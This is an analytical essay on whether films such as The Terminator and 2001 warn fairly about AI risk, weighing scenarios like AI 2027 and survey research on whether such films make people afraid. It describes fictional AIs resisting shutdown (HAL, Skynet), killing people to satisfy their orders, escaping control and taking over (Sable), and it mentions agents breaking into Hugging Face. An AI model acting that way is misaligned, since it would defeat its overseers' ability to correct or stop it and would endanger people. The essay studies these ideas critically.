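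Some sceptics make a more respectable version of this mistake. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, record an argument that AI could become an existential risk only if a long chain of conditions were met, and that one failure anywhere in the chain "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as systems become more sophisticated. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't answer the argument. A better answer is that a failed condition rules out only the routes to disaster that depend on it. To get a low figure for the overall risk, a sceptic would have to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for every route, then add the results, allowing for any overlap.

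## The view that such films give fair warning

Some people who worry about AI think the critics of these films concede too much. These people accept that no computer will send an android back through time, but say the films are right about the main danger, which is that people may build a machine more powerful than themselves without making sure its goals match theirs. This view is older than *The Terminator*, but people who hold it read the film like a fable, whose moral can be sound even though animals do not talk.

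### Literal wishes

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used fables to explain a problem with machines that learn. He reported that a checkers program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener disagreed with the common assumption that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, and that people would therefore stay in charge of it. He also thought that a machine much faster than its operators could do damage before they understood what it was doing.

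Wiener's first fable was the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in the library, he might have drowned before finding it. He also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then brings him £200 in consolation for the son's death in the machinery.

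Wiener argued that magic in such tales follows instructions literally. He expected the same trouble in real life when people work with machines without fully communicating what they want. If nobody can intervene once the machine has started, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell made much the same argument 54 years later, also using the tale of the apprentice.

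Wiener's example of the genie in the *Arabian Nights* doesn't fit, because the genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. The fisherman's problem is a hostile genie, not a badly worded wish. Other writers of the time read the old stories even more loosely. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, took both the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster to express an ancient fear of human arrogance. Wiener's reading is more useful because an engineer can act on it by comparing what the owner told the machine to do with what the owner wanted.

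I. J. Good, whose "intelligence explosion" Vinge later built on, was far more hopeful about such machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that mankind's survival depended on building one early. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. Good made the remark in passing and qualified it with "sometimes". He was recommending stories as a place to find considerations that engineers had overlooked, which is also the use that Yudkowsky allows.

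### The case for *The Terminator*

The fullest defence of the films comes from a blogger who uses the name skluug and claims "zero relevant expertise". *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) begins with a podcast on which the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked his colleague Kelsey Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper replied that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*, and she made fun of robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity. skluug thought the answer was yes, because people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These two possibilities make the story plausible as fiction, and they are also the reasons researchers give for worrying.

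skluug answered the complaint that real AI would not hate anyone by saying that Skynet doesn't either. In the first *Terminator* film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet defends itself against operators who try to pull the plug, which is close to what Russell and Yudkowsky warn about. skluug suspected that critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech about how loathsome humans are.

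skluug conceded that Skynet never does anything especially clever and that people fight it on roughly equal terms. A real superhuman AI might leave them no chance, but that would make the danger "worse than *Terminator*" and not unlike it. Another journalist had contrasted the film with the forecasts of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually acquire influence. Christiano answered that by influence he meant control of resources in general, and that control of the military was a central example.

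The essay also argues that denying the resemblance is bad tactics, because someone who tells an audience that AI risk is nothing like *Terminator*, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, will sound confused or evasive. Eden had the opposite worry, that the comparison makes the subject look silly. Both effects are possible and probably differ between audiences, but neither writer measured them. skluug's explanation of why the stories exist is weaker. He thinks people write about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so, but people also write about ghosts, so the fact that such stories exist is little evidence that the danger is real.

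The defence depends on viewers having noticed Skynet's motive. Yglesias, who endorsed the essay in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, has seen the first two films dozens of times. But he thought people who saw them once, twenty years ago, mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights, which take up most of the screen time.

James Cameron, who directed both films, is sure he gave a warning. In July 2026 the Associated Press published a guide to films about AI, which ran as ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026). It quoted Cameron as saying "recently" that "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen", though the link under those words leads to a 2023 *Variety* article. Cameron has a point about the military, since a viewer in 1984 could have learned that it was unwise to let a computer run the nuclear defences. But the film spends only a few lines of dialogue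 on the subject and does not explain why the computer would go wrong.

By September 2026 journalists were using the films to interpret the news. NPR broadcast *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies. The presenter, Scott Detrow, said Cameron's old films now felt like important real-life warnings, though he did not think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, preferred *Ex Machina* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because in those films the makers mean well and the consequences are unintended. At the end of *Ex Machina*, he said, viewers realise they never knew what the robot was thinking. He had the same feeling when he read the messages that AI agents exchanged while breaking into the company Hugging Face that July, but he was not sure the world was heading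 for "*The Terminator* scenario just yet".

NPR's programme also supports Yglesias's point about what people remember. It opened with the soldier's speech about Skynet but left out the sentence in which Skynet sees people as a threat. A listener would have heard only that the machine got smart and decided on extermination. The clip about pulling the plug came later.

### HAL's orders

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001* (1968), kills four of the five people on board. The film hardly explains why. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with the director Stanley Kubrick, gave the reason in his novel of the same name, and the sequel *2010* (1984) repeats it. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately and conceal nothing, but officials ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake.

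Either instruction would have been harmless by itself. The difficulty appears when HAL's options are set side by side:

| What HAL could do | Avoids deceiving the crew | Keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the astronauts | yes | no |
| Lie to them | no | yes |
| Carry on without them | yes | yes |

Killing the crew satisfies both instructions, because it leaves nobody to deceive. The officials presumably took it for granted that the astronauts should stay alive, but HAL would have had to rank their survival above the two instructions for that to protect them. As with a wish made on the monkey's paw, the instructions are carried out in a way that nobody intended, though here there are two of them. HAL then discovers that the astronauts plan to disconnect it, which would also endanger the voyage. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," it tells the survivor.

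HAL shows no sign of hating the crew, yet the Associated Press guide describes it as "maliciously eliminating" them, so even professional film writers can mistake its motive. Kubrick and Clarke made the mistake easy by giving HAL a soft, sinister voice and a red eye, and by having it plead for its life. Clarke also described the conflict between HAL's orders as something like a nervous breakdown. A real system with contradictory orders would more often follow one and neglect the other. For the conflict to lead to murder, the machine must also be able to make long plans and must treat the crew's deaths as an acceptable means.

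### Skynet's reason to fight

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet answers the attempt to switch it off by firing missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies at home. The plot matches Russell's claim that a machine can resist people without disliking them. It also accurately shows that an off switch is of little use when the machine already controls the weapons and acts faster than its operators.

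Wiener had described a similar machine in 1960, and he explained its behaviour better. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to push the nuclear button. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because that many wars would probably wipe out humanity, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

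Cameron's script gives Skynet no comparable purpose. It becomes self-aware and immediately wants to live, which is the unexplained survival instinct that LeCun objects to. Starting a nuclear war is also a strange way for a computer to defend itself when it depends on power stations and factories. A more capable planner might have behaved well until it no longer needed them, giving its operators no reason to panic.

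The defence of Skynet applies only partly to *Delete*. The AI in *Delete* condemns people for being violent, which is the kind of motive that critics wrongly attribute to Skynet. Its hunt for Jesse and Daniel makes more sense, because an agent with quite different goals might also hunt them to keep them away from the disk.

### Scenarios with dates

Researchers have also written stories about AI catastrophe. Although Yudkowsky objects to using fiction as evidence, he and Nate Soares included one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the story, an AI called Sable escapes the control of the company that trained it, acquires money and computers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares present these events as one possible route and are confident only about the ending, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without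 knowing the moves. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the story very hard to check, since hardly anything that happens before the catastrophe could count against it.

*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it trains increasingly capable systems. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Well before that, OpenBrain's staff wonder whether an early system is honest or has only learned to be honest about things they can check, a stage that *Delete* lacks. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one supplies hypotheses to examine, even if its particular sequence of events is unlikely.

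State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), part of an annual review of the field, lists a named event, a threshold and a deadline as the features that make a forecast checkable. Its publishers never edit a forecast's wording after publication. They grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of "partial" verdicts. In 2026 they gave their ten forecasts from the previous year two hits, five partials and three misses. *Terminator 2* meets these standards fairly well, since it named an event, a nuclear war, and a date in August 1997, but no such war happened.

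The authors of *AI 2027* published their own marks in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number they asked how fast reality was moving compared with the story, so that 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. At that rate, what takes twelve months in the story takes about eighteen and a half in reality. Some of the individual results were:

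| Subject | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They could have reported a better figure, 0.75, by averaging the fifteen individual predictions, but seven of those concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. They admitted that one passage, on how companies train models, had already been true when they published it. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of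 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. They could not decide whether this was right, because in the later "MechaHitler" episode xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler partly in response to users and partly unprompted.

Six months later Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Some of the rise may come from their dropping the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow. They thought the scenario's account of the automation of programming in early 2026 was "very on-point". Mid-2026 was "more of a miss", since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress, but AI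 seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

These marks are useful evidence about the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will turn on people, which is the part of *AI 2027* that most resembles a film. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned the way they would grade a test score, at least until something goes badly wrong. Another reader complained to the AI Futures Project that the scenario has companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often. The 2025 predictions by Kokotajlo and his colleagues also covered only a few months, which left little time for them to prove wrong.

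In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he got nearly all of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the surge in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. This praise deserves somewhat less weight because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*.

### Choosing the films afterwards

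The main objection to the fair-warning view is that people choose the films after they know what has happened. When NPR's journalists looked for films that fitted the news of September 2026, they had no reason to mention "The Metal Giants" and its three-hundred-foot robots. WTOP, a Washington news station, carried a fuller version of the Associated Press guide, which shows how easy it is to find a film that fits. The guide praises *Blade Runner*, set in 2019, for its video calls and smart homes, and puts the flying cars in brackets. It calls *Simone*, a comedy about a computer-generated actress, "hauntingly relevant" to actors who fear for their jobs. It also includes *Interstellar*, whose helpful robot has no fear of its own destruction and which would now look prophetic if AI had caused no trouble.

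Suppose that each of the 169 films in Maynard's collection had only a 2% chance of resembling later events by luck, independently of the others. About three of them would be expected to match, and the chance of at least one match would be:

1 − 0.98<sup>169</sup> ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

A single film that fits the news is therefore very poor evidence that its writers understood anything about AI. Forecasters also benefit from selective memory. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes I. J. Good's prediction that someone would, more likely than not, build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. People remember Good for the idea of an intelligence explosion and mostly forget the date. Readers may also have noticed Kokotajlo partly because his 2021 forecast turned out well when other people's did not.

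The best reply is that the fair-warning view doesn't need the films to be predictions. Wiener argued that incomplete instructions to a fast machine would lead to trouble, and his argument would be just as good if Jacobs had never written about a monkey's paw. Whether it holds for real machines doesn't depend on which films people select. It also helps to choose the film before the events it is compared with. skluug named *The Terminator* in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and he named the features that mattered: a machine more powerful than people, with different goals, that attacks them as a means to an end. He couldn't have chosen those features to suit the incidents of 2026, so the incidents are a fairer test of his reading than of NPR's.

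This reply defends less of the films than Cameron would like. It supports HAL's remark about the mission and the soldier's sentence about a threat, but not the awakening at 2:14 a.m. or the androids. A viewer who has not already heard the argument cannot tell which parts to take seriously. Someone who saw Cameron's film in 1984 and heeded its warning would have wanted to keep computers away from missiles, but would have seen no reason to worry about a bottle factory.

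## Whether watching such films makes people more afraid

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter doubt that *The Terminator* changed most people's minds about AI. Critics who blame the film for public fear and defenders who credit it with a useful warning both assume that it did. In a survey experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly*, Young and Carpenter found no significant effect on the general population. They later wrote an article for Good Authority, where political scientists write for general readers, in reply to Ed Finn, who had argued in the *New York Times* that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI.

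### A reminder of killer robots

Researchers chose to study the dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and newspapers often illustrate the subject with a picture from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering.

Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". Everyone was also asked which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which feature killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving an opinion on the weapons, and the other half afterwards. By the availability heuristic, people who had just reported seeing *The Terminator* should have been more hostile to the weapons.

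Neither change made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already reported the result about wording in 2013. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) describes a YouGov survey of Americans conducted between 10 and 12 May that year, three months before *Delete* came out. In a blog post about the survey, Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, whatever anyone calls them, though she thought the name did help the campaign get into the news.

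Heavy viewers of science fiction were an exception. They were more likely to oppose the weapons, and Young and Carpenter found that opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first, though only among the most devoted fans. Since the researchers controlled the order of the questions, the reminder probably caused the extra opposition. But they did not control who became a fan, so something else about these people may explain why they opposed the weapons to begin with. The result also comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find one that differs by chance.

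When people explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, which Young and Carpenter took as a sign that the fear comes from the weapons and not from films. That may be right, but people do not always know where their fears come from. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons, wondered whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films, in a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018). Young and Carpenter's experiment cannot answer that question, because nobody in it watched anything. They compared Americans who had just thought about these films with Americans who had not, and nearly everyone in both groups had known about Skynet for years.

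### What "no significant effect" rules out

"No significant effect" means only that any difference was too small for the study to tell apart from chance, so the films may still have had an effect. The size of the effect a study can miss depends mainly on how many people took part.

Researchers usually measure such differences in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers are spread. If people rate their fear of AI from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a film that raises the average rating by 0.2 has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. To detect an effect of size *d*, a study with two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

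*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 15.7 / *d*<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, at which researchers accept a one-in-twenty risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group. Young and Carpenter's test of question order had 500 people in each group, so the smallest effect they could reliably detect was the square root of 15.7 / 500, or about 0.18.

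The last column of the table expresses these effects in more familiar terms, assuming that half the public is afraid of AI before seeing a film, that levels of fear follow a bell curve, and that the film changes everyone's level of fear by the same amount.

| People in each group | Smallest effect reliably detected (standard deviations) | Share afraid would rise from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.75 | 77% |
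| 50 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 500 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 1,570 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 6,280 | 0.05 | 52% |

If a reminder of killer robots had an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment with two groups of 500 would detect it only about 35% of the time. Even if both groups gave the same average answer, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.12 standard deviations either way. Young and Carpenter can therefore rule out that a reminder frightens a large share of people, but they can't rule out a shift of four percentage points, which would be about ten million American adults.

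The samples of fans are much smaller. If one person in ten counted as a heavy viewer, each version of the questionnaire would have had only about 50 of them, and the study would reliably detect only effects of 0.56 or more. When a study this small finds a significant effect, it has often overestimated the effect's size, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

### Science-fiction viewers who like AI

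In the United States, people who watch the most science fiction seem to like AI more than those who don't watch it, the opposite of what we would expect if films about murderous computers put people off AI. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports on interviews with about 1,900 adults, which the National Opinion Research Center conducted in March 2020 for a team led by Paul Brewer, a professor of communication. Of those who frequently watched science fiction, 67% thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it.

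We can learn little about the films' effect from this gap, because people who already like technology are more likely to watch science fiction. For example, the films could have lowered the share of frequent viewers who favoured AI from 72% to 67%. The survey would still have shown 67% against 55%, and the films would have looked harmless or even helpful.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this problem by controlling for age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and other habits. It combines three questions into a scale from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour). With these controls, viewers and non-viewers no longer differed significantly.

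The researchers surveyed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn to see whose opinions had changed. Science-fiction viewing did not predict a change in either direction. Allowing for the margin of error, near-daily viewers' support could have changed by anywhere from a fall of about 0.12 points to a rise of about 0.24 points, relative to that of people who hardly ever watched. That is good evidence against a large effect over six months. However, the question about viewing covered all science fiction, so it did not separate stories about hostile machines, such as Skynet, from those about friendly ones, such as the android in *Star Trek*.

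Brewer and colleagues found larger differences when they looked at combinations of habits. The table shows the level of support their statistical model predicted on the 0–4 scale.

| Other habit | Does not watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
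| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which in 2020 presented AI as progress more often than as a threat, made the friendly machines in fiction seem more believable and the hostile ones less so. Conversation may have had the opposite effect, because frightening films are more fun to talk about. Both explanations are guesses, since the survey did not record what anyone said. Brewer and colleagues also warn against overstating the importance of these combinations, which together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's opinions.

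In the March interviews, the researchers had asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936, or just under 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Robots came up in 554 people's answers, and some of those people may have been thinking of robots in films. People who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else. Frequent viewers were no more likely than others to answer that AI would take over, take people's jobs or otherwise get out of control.

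In an experiment published in 2021, four members of the team had also shown people short texts with pictures of menacing film characters, such as Skynet and Ultron, or of helpful robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing picture with a text about AI getting out of control. Frightening images may therefore harm AI's reputation most when people are also given a reason to take them seriously. This would matter more in the autumn of 2026, with AI incidents in the news, than it did in 2020.

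### A whole film about a robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues used a more direct method, showing people a film. They randomly assigned 29 of 56 students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory and the service robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists and a man who claims to have invented a time machine. It has no robots, and the two groups found their films equally absorbing.

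The students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a robot could do for an old person. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large when the students answered again online about two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot themselves or for a relative. Their average was 0.16 points higher, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the film might have done anything from lowering their willingness by a third of a point to raising it by two thirds.

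Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of service robots felt more strongly that such robots suited them, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned the film at random, but not how clear a student's idea of the robots was or how well the robots seemed to suit them. A student who already liked robots might have scored high on both.

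With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. Few films are likely to change people's intentions that much. Appel and colleagues also point out that a film in which the technology is dangerous might have had a more negative effect. So we can learn very little from their experiment about whether *Delete* would frighten anyone. The experiment's most useful result is that a film can give viewers a clear and lasting picture of a machine without measurably changing what they intend to do.

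### Finding the films realistic

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans on what AI can do. About a fifth (228) ticked "take over the world", far fewer than the 624 who ticked "replace human jobs". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

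Nader and colleagues found that people who thought AI in entertainment was realistic were more likely to believe that AI could take over the world: 24% did, compared with 19% of those who thought it was unrealistic. In a direct comparison of those two groups, a five-point gap could easily be chance. They report a much stronger statistical result, perhaps because their test also included people who had no opinion about realism.

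The people who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future and more open to an affectionate relationship with an AI. They were less likely to think AI could take people's jobs or spy on them. They seem to have believed in the lovable machines that films show as well as the murderous ones. So even if films influence beliefs, they don't necessarily make people more afraid overall.

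Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to discussion groups of students and university staff. The groups talked about bias, privacy and surveillance more often than doomsday. Only one person thought a catastrophe was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the films. They thought the more likely danger was an AI that was very clever in one way and "extremely stupid" in another, which might turn the world to ash while trying to "optimize some product". Wiener had made the same point sixty years earlier with his example of a bottle factory.

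### What people can imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, think researchers have concentrated too much on fear. They argue that films affect what people can imagine more than what they expect to happen. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. They asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

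Students easily imagined bad futures. They described people fleeing from robots through burning cities, and about a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, and mostly about convenience, such as robots that do the washing-up and houses that obey spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap".

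Few of the students expected the bad futures to come true. Six thought science fiction was entirely unrealistic, two thought it was highly realistic, and most thought it had some truth but was greatly exaggerated. They tended to put the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so unfair to it. Students in the second round, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar programs, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

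This fits earlier research on films and genetics. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* reviewed studies of how audiences use what they see, and many of these found that people treat fiction critically, as something to think and talk with. In one study, students "found facts in fictions and fictions in facts".

It is harder to show that films cause the imagination gap. Every student interviewed in Budapest had grown up surrounded by these stories. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Without a comparison group, Vicsek and Pinter cannot tell whether people unfamiliar with the stories would find disasters just as easy to describe. A city on fire may be easier to imagine than a well-run one, whether or not robots are involved. Still, the interviews show that people can know a film's plot in detail and use it constantly in conversation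 without believing it, which questions about fear alone would not reveal.

### Why the answers differ

Researchers disagree about whether films have much effect on attitudes. Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed nine studies and concluded that hostile portrayals significantly increase fear of AI, especially among younger people. Their method may have biased this result, because they searched for phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes" and accepted only articles about the influence of such stereotypes. This could have excluded research on viewing in general. They also summarised the studies in words without calculating an average effect, so the review does not estimate how much fear a film adds.

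*Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, found that 67.5% acknowledged science-fiction films as a primary influence on their views. This does not necessarily mean the films made them more afraid. The students were optimistic about AI in medicine and worried about misuse and loss of control.

Self-reports are a poor way to find out what changed someone's mind. To answer accurately, people would have to know what they would think if they had never seen the films, and nobody knows that. People can also underestimate the films' influence. Eight of the 60 students in Budapest told Vicsek and Pinter that science fiction had not influenced them, yet seven of those eight brought it up unprompted. They may still have been right, since anyone can mention a film without believing it. But this suggests that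 asking people how much films have affected them mostly reveals whether they find such an influence plausible.

The studies also measured different things. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, Brewer and colleagues about support for developing AI, and Appel and colleagues about a robot that helps the elderly. Someone could easily want a ban on armed robots, favour more money for AI research and still not want a robot to care for her grandmother. Her answers would count as evidence that films frighten people in one study and as evidence against this in another.

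The studies also cover different lengths of time. Young and Carpenter took measurements a few minutes after a reminder, Appel and colleagues did so up to about two weeks after a film, and Brewer and colleagues covered six months of ordinary viewing. None covered the years of exposure that cultivation theory is about. A short experiment could overestimate the influence of films if the fear soon fades, or underestimate it if people have absorbed the idea of a robot uprising since childhood and one more film changes little.

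### A study that could settle part of it

Few experiments have randomly assigned people to watch or read a story about hostile AI and then measured their fear. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suggest one reason researchers have been slow to run experiments on future technologies in general. Scientists may not want to rely on people's reactions to a simulated future when it is hard to know whether they would react the same way to the real one. That worry matters less here, because these experiments test the effect of the fiction itself.

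Such a study could borrow features from three recent experiments. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which is about science funding rather than AI, assigned 1,007 Americans to one of three tasks: using an AI program to write a personal story about delayed medical care, reading a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, or using the same program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The irrelevant task separates the effect of the story from the effect of spending six minutes with the program.

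*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) recorded participants' opinions of AI before and after they read a packet of articles, which for one group described severe, large-scale risks. The study used articles rather than fiction, but measuring the same people twice makes a small change easier to see. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) had people read about an invented AI called Corion, varying whether it was autonomous in one experiment and whether it had feelings in another. Films about hostile AI usually give the machine both traits, so testing them separately would help show which one frightens people.

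A good study might have one group watch films about hostile AI, another watch films with friendly AI, and a third watch equally violent thrillers with human villains. The thrillers matter because a violent film may leave viewers anxious about everything for an hour or two. Each group would need several films, so that the result did not depend on the acting or script of a single film.

The researchers would ask for opinions some weeks before the film, in a survey about many subjects, so that nobody guessed the purpose. They would ask again the day after the film, two weeks later and six months later. They would ask separately about fear of a takeover, support for research, support for regulation and willingness to use AI, and would publish their analysis plan before collecting any data.

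To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the study would need about 1,570 people in each group at the final interview. Brewer and colleagues kept 62% of their sample for six months. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 2,530 people in each group, or 7,600 in all. Most participants would also have to watch the films properly. If only half did, the average difference between the groups would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and each group would have to be four times as large. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce the numbers somewhat, because researchers could then measure how each person's opinions changed.

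If such a study found no difference, the margin of error would be at most about 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers could then fairly conclude that watching a few of these films does not make people noticeably more afraid of AI. The study still could not measure the effect of growing up with stories about hostile machines. For that, researchers would have to follow two similar groups of children for years and keep one group from seeing or hearing about characters such as Skynet and Ultron. Families would not agree to this, and the children would hear about the characters at school anyway.

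## What the public fears about AI today

In polls, large majorities worry about lost jobs and false information. Many people also expect AI to escape human control, but they find it harder to believe that it will be conscious or see humans as a threat. If films like *Delete* had set the public's expectations, people would instead mainly fear a conscious, hostile machine.

### Jobs, false information and human skills

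*AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes several of the largest recent polls. In the broadest, Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. It found that 52% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and 59% agreed that such products have more benefits than drawbacks. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

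Americans are more worried about AI than the average. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 of them how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, and 10% said more excited than concerned. The table shows what Americans told Pew and Elon University about specific effects of AI.

| Subject | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5,410 adults, August 2024 (Pew) | 64% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 5% expect more |
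| False information | the same survey | 66% are extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI |
| News | the same survey | 10% expect AI to have a positive effect on the news people get |
| Mental well-being | 1,005 adults, July 2025 (Elon) | 55% expect a negative effect by 2035 |
| Ability to reflect on one's own thinking | the same survey | 53% expect a negative effect by 2035 |
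| Social and emotional intelligence | the same survey | 51% expect a negative effect by 2035 |

None of these fears depends on machines having minds of their own. For example, an employer can replace a clerk with a program that has no ambitions.

People also seem to fear more for other people's jobs than for their own. Only 11% of Ipsos respondents thought AI was very likely to replace their job within five years, and 56% thought it unlikely. The comparison with Pew's 64% is rough because Pew surveyed only Americans and asked about the next twenty years.

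All these polls are more than a year old. A poll taken after July 2026, when AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, might well find more fear of losing control.

### Two questions about extinction

Polls about AI and human extinction differ so much that someone could cite them as evidence of either panic or indifference. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 47.9% of American adults agreed that AI is "likely to cause human extinction". In April 2023, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. About 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

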